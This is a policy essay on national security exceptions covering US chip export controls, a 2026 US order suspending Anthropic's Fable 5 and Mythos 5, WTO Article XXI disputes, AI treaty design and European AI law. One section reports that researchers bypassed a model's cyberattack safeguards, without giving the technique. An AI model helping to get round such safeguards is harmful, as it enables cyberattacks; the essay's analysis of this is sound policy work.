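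Under the older rules, a Chinese company that couldn't import chips could rent them over the internet from a data centre in another country. The rules in force since 19 November 2026 are meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions this way, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because it was worried about diversion, but it excluded many American-owned buyers there.

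"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H200 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a provider can't stay under the threshold by splitting a large customer's work between small sites.

### The military case and the sales to China

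BIS justified the 2022 controls by saying that advanced computing would help China design weapons of mass destruction, build autonomous systems, and make faster and more accurate military decisions. It also cited surveillance and human rights abuses. Military and commercial systems use the same chips, and Chinese policy encourages companies to share technology with the armed forces. American officials therefore concluded that they could not rely on promises about who would use a chip, and restricted exports to the whole country.

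In 2022, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found evidence of military demand in public Chinese military purchasing records, where they identified 97 AI chips, nearly all of American design. But that is a small number, and an army that needs only a few hundred chips can smuggle them. The controls are better suited to limiting very large training runs, which need tens of thousands of chips. They are therefore most effective against China's AI industry as a whole, including its commercial part, so the security case for them depends on how much that industry strengthens the military.

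In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader aim, saying that the United States had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. A lead can serve defence, but it also covers market share, and a policy with that aim has no obvious stopping point.

The H200 sales are the best test of consistency. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that licences to export H200s and comparable chips to China would be refused. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* connects the change to President Trump's December 2025 offer to allow the sales if the government received 25% of the revenue. The government collects the money through a tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia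 must import them into the United States and pay 25% on them before shipping them to China. The chips probably take this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and federal law forbids fees for export licences.

According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the US government approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. If the tariff applied to the full sale price, it raised about $600 million.

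The payment does not make the chips less useful to an army, nor does it prove that the original danger was invented, since a government can decide that a sale is safe and then tax it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) describes the sales as a way to strengthen national security. Supporters argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, take customers from Chinese chipmakers and help pay for the next American design. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues more generally that overly strict controls cut off the revenue high-tech companies need for research, and that China is both their best customer and their biggest threat.

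Selling H200s to China is consistent policy if the government wants to preserve a US lead, because by 2026 Nvidia had a newer generation of chips that China could not buy. The sales are hard to defend if the government fears that computing power will help China design weapons, since an H200 has about three times the processing performance of the A100, one of the chips that BIS judged too dangerous in 2022. The sales also depend on screening customers, although the 2022 policy assumed that Washington could not reliably tell civilian users from military ones.

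Under the remote-access rule, a foreign data centre needs scrutiny if it gives Chinese companies the equivalent of 760 H200s. Yet AsiaOne, citing Reuters, reports that several Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, some 13 times as many. Remote access and direct purchase both require a licence, so the rules don't formally conflict, and the remote-access rule also covers newer chips. But much depends on the standard for granting licences, which may have slipped. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of BIS pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

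Nvidia stopped the shipments in November 2026 without giving a reason. By then, Beijing had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without Chinese approval to enter the mainland.

### China's charge and China's own controls

Chinese officials have said since 2022 that Washington is "overstretching" the concept of national security. They argue that US export controls reach ordinary commerce and are really meant to hold back China's development, and they have also taken this argument to the World Trade Organization. Some Western scholars partly agree. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson 2025) calls the United States an extreme example of a country hampering a competitor's AI and suggests that US chip controls might be described as a "beggar thy neighbour" policy, one that benefits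 a country at others' expense.

The charge is fair about scope, because controls on an entire country's AI industry cover far more than military computing. The revenue-sharing deals also made it harder to deny a commercial motive. But the charge is weak if it means that no security danger exists, given the purchasing records and the Chinese military's interest in AI. Broad controls can also be justified if narrower ones would fail, which China's policy of mixing civilian and military technology makes more likely.

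China's controls on rare earths raise the same questions. These metals are used in powerful magnets for electric cars and wind turbines, as well as missiles and fighter aircraft. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, citing national security. Car factories in several countries soon ran short of magnets.

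On 9 October 2025 China announced much wider rules, which added five metals and would have covered some goods made entirely outside China. A foreign-made magnet worth $1,000 could have needed a Chinese licence if it contained one dollar's worth of Chinese rare earths. Chinese officials said foreign organisations had passed rare earths to military users, and the rules would generally have barred sales to foreign armed forces.

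China had cited a security interest, and refusing to supply metals for a rival's missiles is as understandable as refusing to supply chips for a rival's weapons design. But the April controls applied to buyers everywhere, including carmakers in countries that had no dispute with China, and their timing suggested a response to the tariffs. China's October rules copied the American practice of regulating foreign-made goods, which Beijing had condemned for years. The American remote-access rule goes further than the October rules in one respect, because Morrison Foerster finds that it sets no minimum American content below which a foreign-made product is exempt.

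After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October 2025, China suspended the October rules for a year. The United States also suspended for a year a new rule extending its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Both governments had presented these measures as necessary for national security, yet both bargained with them. Neither justified its concession as accepting one danger to remove a greater one, though a state can reasonably make that trade.

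In *The National Security Internet*, Chander (2026) sees the same pattern in how the two countries treat data, apps, connected cars and AI models. He thinks such controls invite retaliation and are easy to evade, but he accepts that the fear of foreign surveillance behind many of them is real.

### The 18-day shutdown of June 2026

In June 2026 the United States used export law against an AI model for the first time. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes a 24-hour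 scramble after Amazon's chief executive took the findings to the treasury secretary.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

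Lutnick warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain what those users would do with the models, and Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

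David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's view that a tester had found a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the Amazon tests on other models, several less capable ones identified the same flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had produced code to exploit a flaw, every model tested could do the same, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If so, the order denied Chinese spies a capability they could already get from a Chinese company. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives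 and experts supported its position in an open letter.

In the government's defence, officials didn't have those tests on 12 June. They had a credible company's report about a model, and Anthropic itself had said that a less restricted version of that model was better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. A short suspension while experts checked whether the bypass gave access to those abilities would have been a sound precaution. But the order was not limited in this way, and it set no standard that Anthropic could meet to end it.

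The order's scope did not match the danger either. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one, but export law covers only foreigners. The order also treated a British hospital the same as a Russian intelligence service. The government's best defence is that a ban limited to Chinese and Russian users might have been easy to evade if Anthropic could not verify nationality. But officials soon found a narrower arrangement. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees.

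The history between the two sides gives another reason for doubt. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on military uses of its models. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. Rasser thinks an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, but argues that even a sound technical case needed a proper process. He proposes a permanent review agency, with allied countries recognising one another's assessments.

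The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic had trained an additional filter that it said blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. It also promised officials earlier access to future models for testing.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. He used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence and takes effect without public consultation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation he cited concerns military-intelligence users from specified countries, although his order covered all foreign nationals.

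The law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Giving a foreigner a model's weights would probably count as a release. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but never sees the weights or code. BIS had earlier taken the view that the mere possibility of access to a technology is not a release, and that cloud computing is a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

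Two arguments favour the government. Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answers might be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build a cyber weapon, though that would more easily justify blocking particular answers than the whole model. The other argument concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a rival's outputs. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, giving access to the model starts to resemble transferring the technology. This argument gained political weight in September 2026, when three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). But the Harvard analysis compares distillation to working out a program's source code from the finished software, which is laborious and has not led BIS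 to treat the finished software as a release.

An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers. Rep. Liccardo's office had already questioned what appeared to be "a significant new application" of export law in its *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). The November chip rule avoids much of the difficulty because it requires a licence for the chips a data centre buys, not for their use. It also deleted the diffusion rule's control category for model weights. Unless Congress passes a new law or BIS writes a new category, officials will probably have to rely on an emergency letter again to restrict another model.

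### How allied governments reacted

Britain spent the weekend after the order asking for an exemption. A source close to President Trump put the chances at "zero", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The European Commission's spokesman said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". These governments objected to having no part in a decision that cut off their own companies, not to keeping advanced AI from hostile states.

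The G7 leaders met in Évian, France, a few days later. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, welcomed Washington's recognition that such models could be dangerous but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, Newsday (2026) reports. He asked the United States not to keep the best AI to itself, and promised more money for France's own industry in case cooperation failed. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that countries would be at fault if they did not diversify their suppliers (Gillies and Ma, 2026).

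European experts disagree about what to do. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin calls for capable European models because American ones can disappear at any time. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks that Europe can't compete with models like Fable 5 and should secure access through contracts, investment in data centres and credible trade threats. Others think the alarm was excessive. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, accepts that the order may have been disproportionate but denies that it was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe.

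At Évian the leaders also discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models despite the ban, according to diplomats cited in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The idea resembles the top tier of the abandoned diffusion rule. It would protect allies from a repeat of June only while Washington kept them on the list, whereas under CoCom they had their own veto.

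## The national security exception in trade law

Foreign buyers usually have no say in export controls, but a government whose companies lose trade can complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Since 2019, WTO panels of three trade specialists have examined several security claims. Most concerned Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty whose rules the WTO took over in 1995. Article XXI lets a member break its trade promises to protect its security. Members still disagree about whether anyone else may judge that member's reasons.

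### What Article XXI permits

Weiler, Arato and colleagues (2025), in *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, reprint the article, which has three paragraphs. Paragraph (a) lets a government withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Paragraph (c) lets it carry out its duties under the UN Charter, such as Security Council sanctions. Most disputes concern paragraph (b), under which a government may take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", followed by a list of circumstances:

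- the action relates to nuclear materials;
- it relates to trade in arms, or to trade in other goods "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment";
- the government takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

The main dispute is over how much of paragraph (b) the words "which it considers" govern. On the narrowest reading, they apply only to "necessary", so a government decides for itself whether it needs a measure. A broader reading also lets it decide what its essential security interests are. The broadest reading covers the listed circumstances too, so a government could declare an emergency that nobody else may question. Article XXI would then be a self-judging clause, meaning that only the state invoking it may interpret it.

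During the drafting of the security exception in July 1947, the Dutch delegate worried about "a very big loophole". The American delegate, whose government had proposed the text, replied that an exception for anything relating to security "would permit anything under the sun". He wanted to leave room for real security needs without protecting "measures which really have a commercial purpose".

### Czechoslovakia's complaint and Sweden's shoes

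The United States began requiring licences for exports to Eastern Europe in 1948, and Czechoslovakia complained to the other GATT members. The GATT Contracting Parties' *Summary Record of the Twenty-Second Meeting* (1949) covers the closing debate and the vote on 8 June. The Czechoslovak delegate said that the United States had interpreted "war material" so broadly that nobody knew what it covered. The American delegate answered that the controls affected only 200 of 3,000 groups of goods.

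Britain's delegate said that every country "must have the last resort on questions relating to its own security", but that members should avoid any step that might undermine the agreement. This was one delegate's opinion, though lawyers often quote it as the principle of the case. The members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to one, with three abstentions and the United States voting in its own favour. Their one-sentence decision gave no reasons. Pakistan's delegate said he voted against the charge because the evidence did not prove it, which suggests he thought other members could examine the facts.

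The Czechoslovak delegate also warned that governments could use the same argument to restrict imports by claiming that dependence on foreign supplies was dangerous. Sweden did this in November 1975, when it set a quota on imported leather shoes, plastic shoes and rubber boots. It argued that its shoe industry was shrinking so fast that the country might be unable to supply itself in a war.

Sweden's quota on ordinary shoes protected a struggling industry as well as the army. A neutral country needs boots in wartime, but Sweden could have stockpiled them or paid a few factories to stay open. Other members doubted that the GATT allowed the quota, and Sweden dropped it for leather and plastic shoes in 1977. No panel ruled on the case, and if Article XXI is self-judging, none could have found the quota unlawful.

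### Russia – Traffic in Transit

From January 2016 Russia made Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan travel through Belarus, under seal and with registration cards, instead of crossing directly from Ukraine. It later applied the rule to goods for Kyrgyzstan and banned some goods from crossing Russia at all. When Ukraine complained, Russia offered no defence of the restrictions under ordinary trade rules and argued that the panel had no power to review them once Russia had invoked Article XXI.

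The panel rejected that argument in April 2019, in the first WTO ruling on the article. It reasoned that the listed circumstances limit a government's discretion, which they could not do if that government decided whether they existed. Whether a war is going on, and whether a measure was taken during it, are questions of fact. Invoking the article therefore does not shield "a challenged measure from all scrutiny".

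| Question | Who decides | Finding on Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a war or other emergency? | The panel | Yes, since 2014 |
| Did the government act during it? | The panel | Yes |
| Which essential security interests were at stake? | The government, in good faith | Russia's account was "minimally satisfactory" |
| Could the measures plausibly protect them? | The panel | They were not implausible |
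| Were the measures necessary? | The government | The panel did not review this |

The panel defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic disagreements are not enough on their own. Essential security interests concern a state's basic functions of protecting its territory and people from outside threats and keeping order at home. Each member may generally define these interests for itself, but it must do so in good faith and may not relabel a trade interest as a security interest. The further a situation is from armed conflict, the more precisely the government must explain what it is protecting.

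Russia won because the emergency it cited was close to war. By December 2016 the UN General Assembly had recognised that the situation involved armed conflict, and several countries had imposed sanctions. The panel considered it irrelevant who had caused the emergency, so Russia could rely on one it had largely created by annexing Crimea. The panel asked only whether the measures were too remote from the emergency to plausibly have a security purpose. The measures restricted trade across a disputed border, and some of them stopped traders from evading Russia's ban on Western food.

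Russia gave the panel little explanation and presented the facts as a "hypothetical question" because, its representative said, there was information it could not disclose. The panel accepted this because the conflict was public knowledge. Judges can therefore sometimes test a claim without seeing secrets, but this method would not help a government whose evidence of danger was secret.

The plausibility test is weak when motives are mixed. *Separating the Political from the Economic* finds obvious economic motives for the restrictions and questions whether Russia acted in good faith. The panel linked the emergency to Ukraine's decision to integrate economically with the European Union instead of Russia's bloc. The panel did not ask whether a narrower measure would have worked, so Sweden's quota might have passed this part of the test if Sweden had faced a real emergency.

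A 2020 panel ruling showed that a government can still fail the plausibility test. Saudi Arabia had cut all ties with Qatar in 2017, and a pirate service, beoutQ, was broadcasting the Qatari company beIN's sports channels. The panel applied an identical exception in the WTO's intellectual property agreement. It accepted measures that kept beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers, since Saudi Arabia was ending all contact with Qataris. But it found that the exception did not cover Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute the pirates, because prosecutors could have acted without dealing with any Qatari and the piracy also harmed rights holders from other countries.

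### The rulings against the United States

In March 2018 the United States put tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, saying that imports threatened its national security by weakening its steel and aluminium industries. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey won rulings against the tariffs in December 2022. On China's complaint, the WTO (2022) panel found that the United States had not acted in time of war or other emergency in international relations. The panels required much more serious international tension than a global metal surplus creates, even if the surplus might damage an industry that an army needs.

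The United States had mostly argued that no panel could review the matter. *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023) notes that the United States also argued in its closing statements that an emergency existed, and that the complaining governments objected to how late this argument came.

The second dispute was over labels on Hong Kong's exports. After China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020, the United States decided that the territory was no longer autonomous enough for separate treatment and required its exports to be labelled "China". Hong Kong, a WTO member in its own right, complained. The panel compared the English text of Article XXI with the equally valid French and Spanish texts, which refer to "grave" international tension. It concluded that an emergency means a breakdown, or near-breakdown, in international relations. Unlike the 2019 panel, it did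 not think an emergency must involve defence or public order.

The panel accepted that events in Hong Kong had caused serious international concern. But the United States had restricted only some areas of its relations with the territory, and the two still had agreements on tax, parcel delivery and air services. Congress had also excluded import restrictions from the sanctions it authorised in 2020.

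This reasoning can put governments that show restraint at a disadvantage. Saudi Arabia cut every tie with Qatar, and the panel in that case counted this as evidence of an emergency, although Japan had called that argument circular. The United States took selective measures, and the ties it kept counted against it. A government that expects to defend itself before a panel therefore has some reason to damage relations more than its security requires.

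### The American case for a self-judging clause

The United States rejects the whole approach. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) gave the fullest account of the US position in its *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2021), filed in the steel and aluminium dispute. The argument starts from the text of the agreement, under which nothing may prevent a member from taking "any action" that it considers necessary to protect "its" interests. The United States contends that no panel can know better than a government what that government considers necessary.

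American lawyers then contrast Article XXI with the GATT's general exceptions, such as the one for health measures, which use "necessary" without "which it considers" and forbid unjustified discrimination. Article XXI includes "which it considers" and does not forbid such discrimination. They also point to a WTO rule on certain other complaints, which applies where a party "considers and a panel or the Appellate Body determines" that a condition holds, so negotiators knew how to provide for review when they wanted it. On this view, the circumstances listed in Article XXI guide a government's judgement, but nobody else can overrule it.

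The United States' most interesting argument comes from the drafting history. Early drafts lacked the words "which it considers". In 1947 the United States proposed similar words and moved the security exception away from the ordinary ones. The American delegate told the drafters that nobody could accuse a member of violating the charter by using the exception, but that another member harmed by its use could seek redress. Australia then withdrew its reservation.

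The United States concludes that the proper remedy is a "non-violation" claim. A panel would calculate the trade benefits that another member had lost, without deciding whether the security measure was justified. The government could keep its measure, but it might have to offer compensation or accept retaliation, which would discourage overextended security claims.

Finally, the United States argues that security decisions rest on an "inherently political and subjective judgment", a phrase from USTR's *Opening Statement of the United States of America* (2021) in the Hong Kong case. On this view, a panel that reviewed such a decision would be replacing the government's judgement with its own.

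That argument is strong on whether an action is necessary, which the 2019 panel left to governments anyway, but weaker on whether a war or grave crisis exists, which outsiders can usually see. The textual argument is also flawed. The phrase "taken in time of war" can describe an action but not an interest, so, as the Hong Kong panel pointed out, the emergency condition must apply to the action itself. The text does not extend "which it considers" to that condition.

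The 2019 panel also used the drafting history against the United States. It found that American officials had disagreed in 1947 about how much of the exception an international body should be able to review, and that those who wanted some review had won a vote. Johnson, in *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*, calls the US claim to have held one clear position for over 70 years "a self-serving reinterpretation of history".

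### Appeals into the void

The rulings did not change US policy. USTR (2022) said the United States would not remove the metal tariffs or "cede decision-making over its essential security to WTO panels". The country also kept the Hong Kong labels, according to Semafor's *WTO rules US can't say Hong Kong products are made in China*.

WTO procedure made it easy for the United States to block the panel reports. A report binds the parties only after the members adopt it, and they cannot adopt it while an appeal is pending. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which needs three members to hear a case. The United States had blocked new appointments for years, so the body lost its ability to hear appeals in December 2019, and its last member left in November 2020. In January 2023 the United States appealed the steel and aluminium reports and the Hong Kong report to this empty body. *United States Notifies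 Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232* explains that this put the steel and aluminium disputes on hold indefinitely. USTR's *Origin Marking Requirement* lists the Hong Kong case as pending.

Saudi Arabia had also appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body when it could no longer hear cases. It later restored relations with Qatar, which dropped the case in 2022. The panel report in the Russian case is different because neither side appealed and WTO members adopted it. Russia praised the report, perhaps because it had won.

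### China's complaint about chip controls

In December 2022 China brought a WTO complaint (DS615) against US export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools. China argued that the controls broke the WTO's rules on equal treatment and its general ban on export restrictions. Aaronson agrees that limiting a competitor's access to chips could breach the principle of non-discrimination. The United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security. By mid-2025 the dispute had not moved beyond consultations, the stage before a panel.

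If a panel did hear the case, the United States could rely on the clause about supplying a military establishment. That clause fits chips for a Chinese weapons laboratory well, but it fits chips for an online retailer only if the word "indirectly" covers China's policy of sharing civilian technology with its armed forces. The 2019 panel thought this part of the article requires a close and genuine relationship between a measure and its aim, which would make controls on a whole country hard to defend.

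The emergency clause looks less promising. The United States could point to military tension with China over Taiwan, which might count as "heightened tension or crisis" under the 2019 definition. But the two countries still trade heavily and their presidents negotiate directly, so relations are far from the breakdown that the Hong Kong panel required.

The controls would probably pass the plausibility test, because denying a rival computing power can plausibly slow its weapons research. China would no doubt cite the 25% payments on H200 sales as evidence of a commercial motive, but a panel that tolerated Russia's mixed motives might tolerate mixed motives here too.

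China has little to gain from pressing the case, since the United States could block an adverse ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which is not functioning. A strict ruling could also hurt China, which would need the same exception to defend its export licences for rare earths. In the Russian case, China asked the panel for "extreme caution" and stressed a member's discretion over its own security.

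### Attempts to rewrite or avoid the exception

After losing in 2022, the United States said it would seek an authoritative interpretation of Article XXI from the WTO's members. That takes a three-quarters majority, which will be hard to win because most governments taking part in these cases rejected the US reading. Since 2020, other members have used a substitute appeals system because the Appellate Body is empty. China and the European Union belong to it, but the United States does not, so the system cannot settle DS615.

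Some trade agreements word the exception differently. The 2018 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) drops the list of circumstances and protects any measure a party considers necessary for its essential security. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), which China and 14 other Asian and Pacific countries signed in 2020, keeps the list but adds protection of critical infrastructure, such as communications and power.

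In *National security and intellectual property protection of critical technologies*, Li and Kasap (2025) propose that willing WTO members set minimum standards on security without the United States and extend the national security exception to cybersecurity. A draft WTO agreement on electronic commerce, which 91 members were negotiating by June 2024, left the existing exception largely unchanged.

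Governments face cyberattacks that the drafters could not have foreseen in 1947. But advanced AI models can find software flaws, so a cybersecurity exception without further limits could cover almost any restriction on such models. The proposal would also not bind the United States, the member that most firmly rejects review.

### Whether an AI treaty should copy the clause

Suppose governments agreed to limit the largest AI training runs and to open data centres to inspectors. The effect of a security exception would depend on its wording and on who interpreted it:

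| Model for the exception | What a government would have to show | Effect on the limits |
|---|---|---|
| GATT, as the United States reads it | That it had invoked the exception | Any member could exempt any project |
| GATT, as the panels read it | A listed circumstance and a plausible link to security | Military projects might escape at any time, and civilian ones in a crisis |
| USMCA | That it considers the measure necessary | Almost as weak as the American reading of GATT |
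| RCEP | As for GATT, or a need to protect infrastructure | A further exemption for AI that defends power or communications networks |

If an AI treaty copied the GATT security exception, paragraph (a) would do more damage than paragraph (b). Information is a minor issue in trade law, so a right to withhold it does other members little harm. But inspectors need information to do their work, and paragraph (a) would let a government withhold any information whose disclosure it considered harmful. The circumstances listed in paragraph (b) do not limit this right.

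The emergency clause is also poorly suited to AI rules. It releases governments from trade promises during a crisis, which makes sense because nobody expects enemies to trade normally. But rivals would be most tempted to race ahead with military AI during a crisis, and the 2019 panel's approach would let the government that caused the crisis use it as an excuse. The mine ban treaty, by contrast, prevents a state at war from leaving.

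The American remedy would not work well either. Lower tariffs on other goods can compensate a country for lost steel sales, but not for the danger from a rival's secret training run.

An AI treaty would do better to protect secrets through managed access, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, and to make a government that withholds something prove its compliance another way. It could add a withdrawal clause like the test ban treaty's, which requires six months' notice. The other parties would then know that a government was leaving, whereas a government using a self-judging exception can remain a member while ignoring the limits. The treaty could also adopt the rule in the WTO's services agreement that members must report their security measures to the others as fully as possible.

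The best argument for copying Article XXI is that some governments might refuse to join without it. The exception could be worth accepting in an agreement on trade in AI chips or services, where most of the business is civilian and a breach mainly costs money. In a treaty that limits dangerous AI, a self-judging exception would persuade governments to sign by removing most of what they were meant to commit to.

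## National security exemptions in European AI law

The Council of Europe's AI treaty and the European Union's AI law both exempt national security and defence, but they limit the exemption in different ways. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Countries outside Europe can also join. The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) directly binds companies and public bodies in its 27 member states.

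| | Framework Convention | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| National security | A party need not apply the Convention | The Act does not apply to systems with exclusively security purposes |
| Defence | Wholly outside the Convention | Same exemption as national security |
| Condition | Exempt activities must respect international law and the party's own democracy | Military, defence or national security must be the only purpose |
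| Private companies | Each party chooses how to deal with them | The Act covers them unless the exemption applies |
| Who can rule on a dispute | No court | National courts and the EU Court of Justice |

### Article 3 of the Framework Convention

Parties to the Convention promise to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence" altogether. The European Commission (2025) explains that this exclusion follows from the Council of Europe's founding Statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work, so it was not a concession made for AI.

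Article 3(2) of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI says a party "shall not be required to apply" the Convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", though it may choose to. "Related to" is broad wording that could cover a system that screens visa applicants as well as one that tracks spies. The official explanatory report extends the exemption to any type of entity, including a private contractor. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls it a "blanket exemption".

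The Convention does not include the words "which it considers", on which the United States relies in trade disputes, so a government is not formally the only judge of its own claim. This makes little difference in practice, because the Convention leaves parties to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

The drafters required exempt activities to be consistent with international law, including human rights obligations, and to respect the party's "democratic institutions and processes". The first requirement mostly restates duties a government already has, so its value depends on what those duties are. Members of the Council of Europe are bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, which does not exclude national security, and people can sue them in the Strasbourg court. Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, finds the new exemption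 hard to justify for that reason. The United States, Canada and Japan, which have also signed the AI treaty, are not subject to any such court. The United States also maintains that its main human rights treaty does not apply to its actions abroad, where its intelligence agencies do much of their work.

The second half of the proviso protects only the democracy of the party using the AI, so other rules of international law would govern an intelligence service's use of AI to interfere in another country's election.

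### Private companies and the negotiations

The Convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the Convention's main obligations to them or by "taking other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, but it can change the declaration at any time.

American negotiators wanted the Convention to cover only public bodies unless a government chose to include companies, while the European Commission wanted companies covered from the start. The final wording lets both sides claim success. Opinio Juris objects that this wording leaves the law uncertain for the private sector, which develops most AI. The declarations so far show how much discretion parties have. Norway will apply the obligations to companies directly, the EU will do so through the AI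 Act, and Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures" without specifying them.

Pressure for the security exemption came partly from inside the EU. The first draft of the Convention had dealt with national security. According to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament meeting shows facial recognition still at the center of AI*, the Czech government, which then chaired meetings of EU member states, offered its partners two options in October 2022: treat the Convention and the AI Act separately, or keep national security out of the Convention "because national security is excluded from the scope of the AI Act". But the AI Act was still a draft, and the European Parliament had not agreed to that exclusion. Governments were thus considering justifying an exemption from the Convention by citing one they had not yet secured in the AI Act.

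The exemption may have made the Convention easier to sign for countries with large intelligence services, such as the United States, Britain and Israel, which all signed on the first day. In late October 2026, the Dutch government database Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026 (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

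The Convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. The EU is not a member state of the Council. Even if four suitable countries had ratified in early December 2026, the Convention would not have entered into force before April 2027.

### Article 2(3) of the AI Act

The AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others that it classes as high-risk. Article 2(3) leaves member states' powers over national security untouched. It also excludes AI systems to the extent that suppliers sell them, or anyone uses them, "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The output of systems never sold in the EU is exempt too if it serves only those purposes, so an intelligence service can use a foreign partner's AI analysis. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but kept this wording,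 as the updated text in *Article 2 Scope* shows.

The word "exclusively" is the most important limit on the exemption. Without it, a company could avoid the Act for a product sold to police forces across Europe by also selling one copy to an intelligence service. The words "in so far" tie the exemption to each use of a system, so the same software can be exempt in one use and covered in another.

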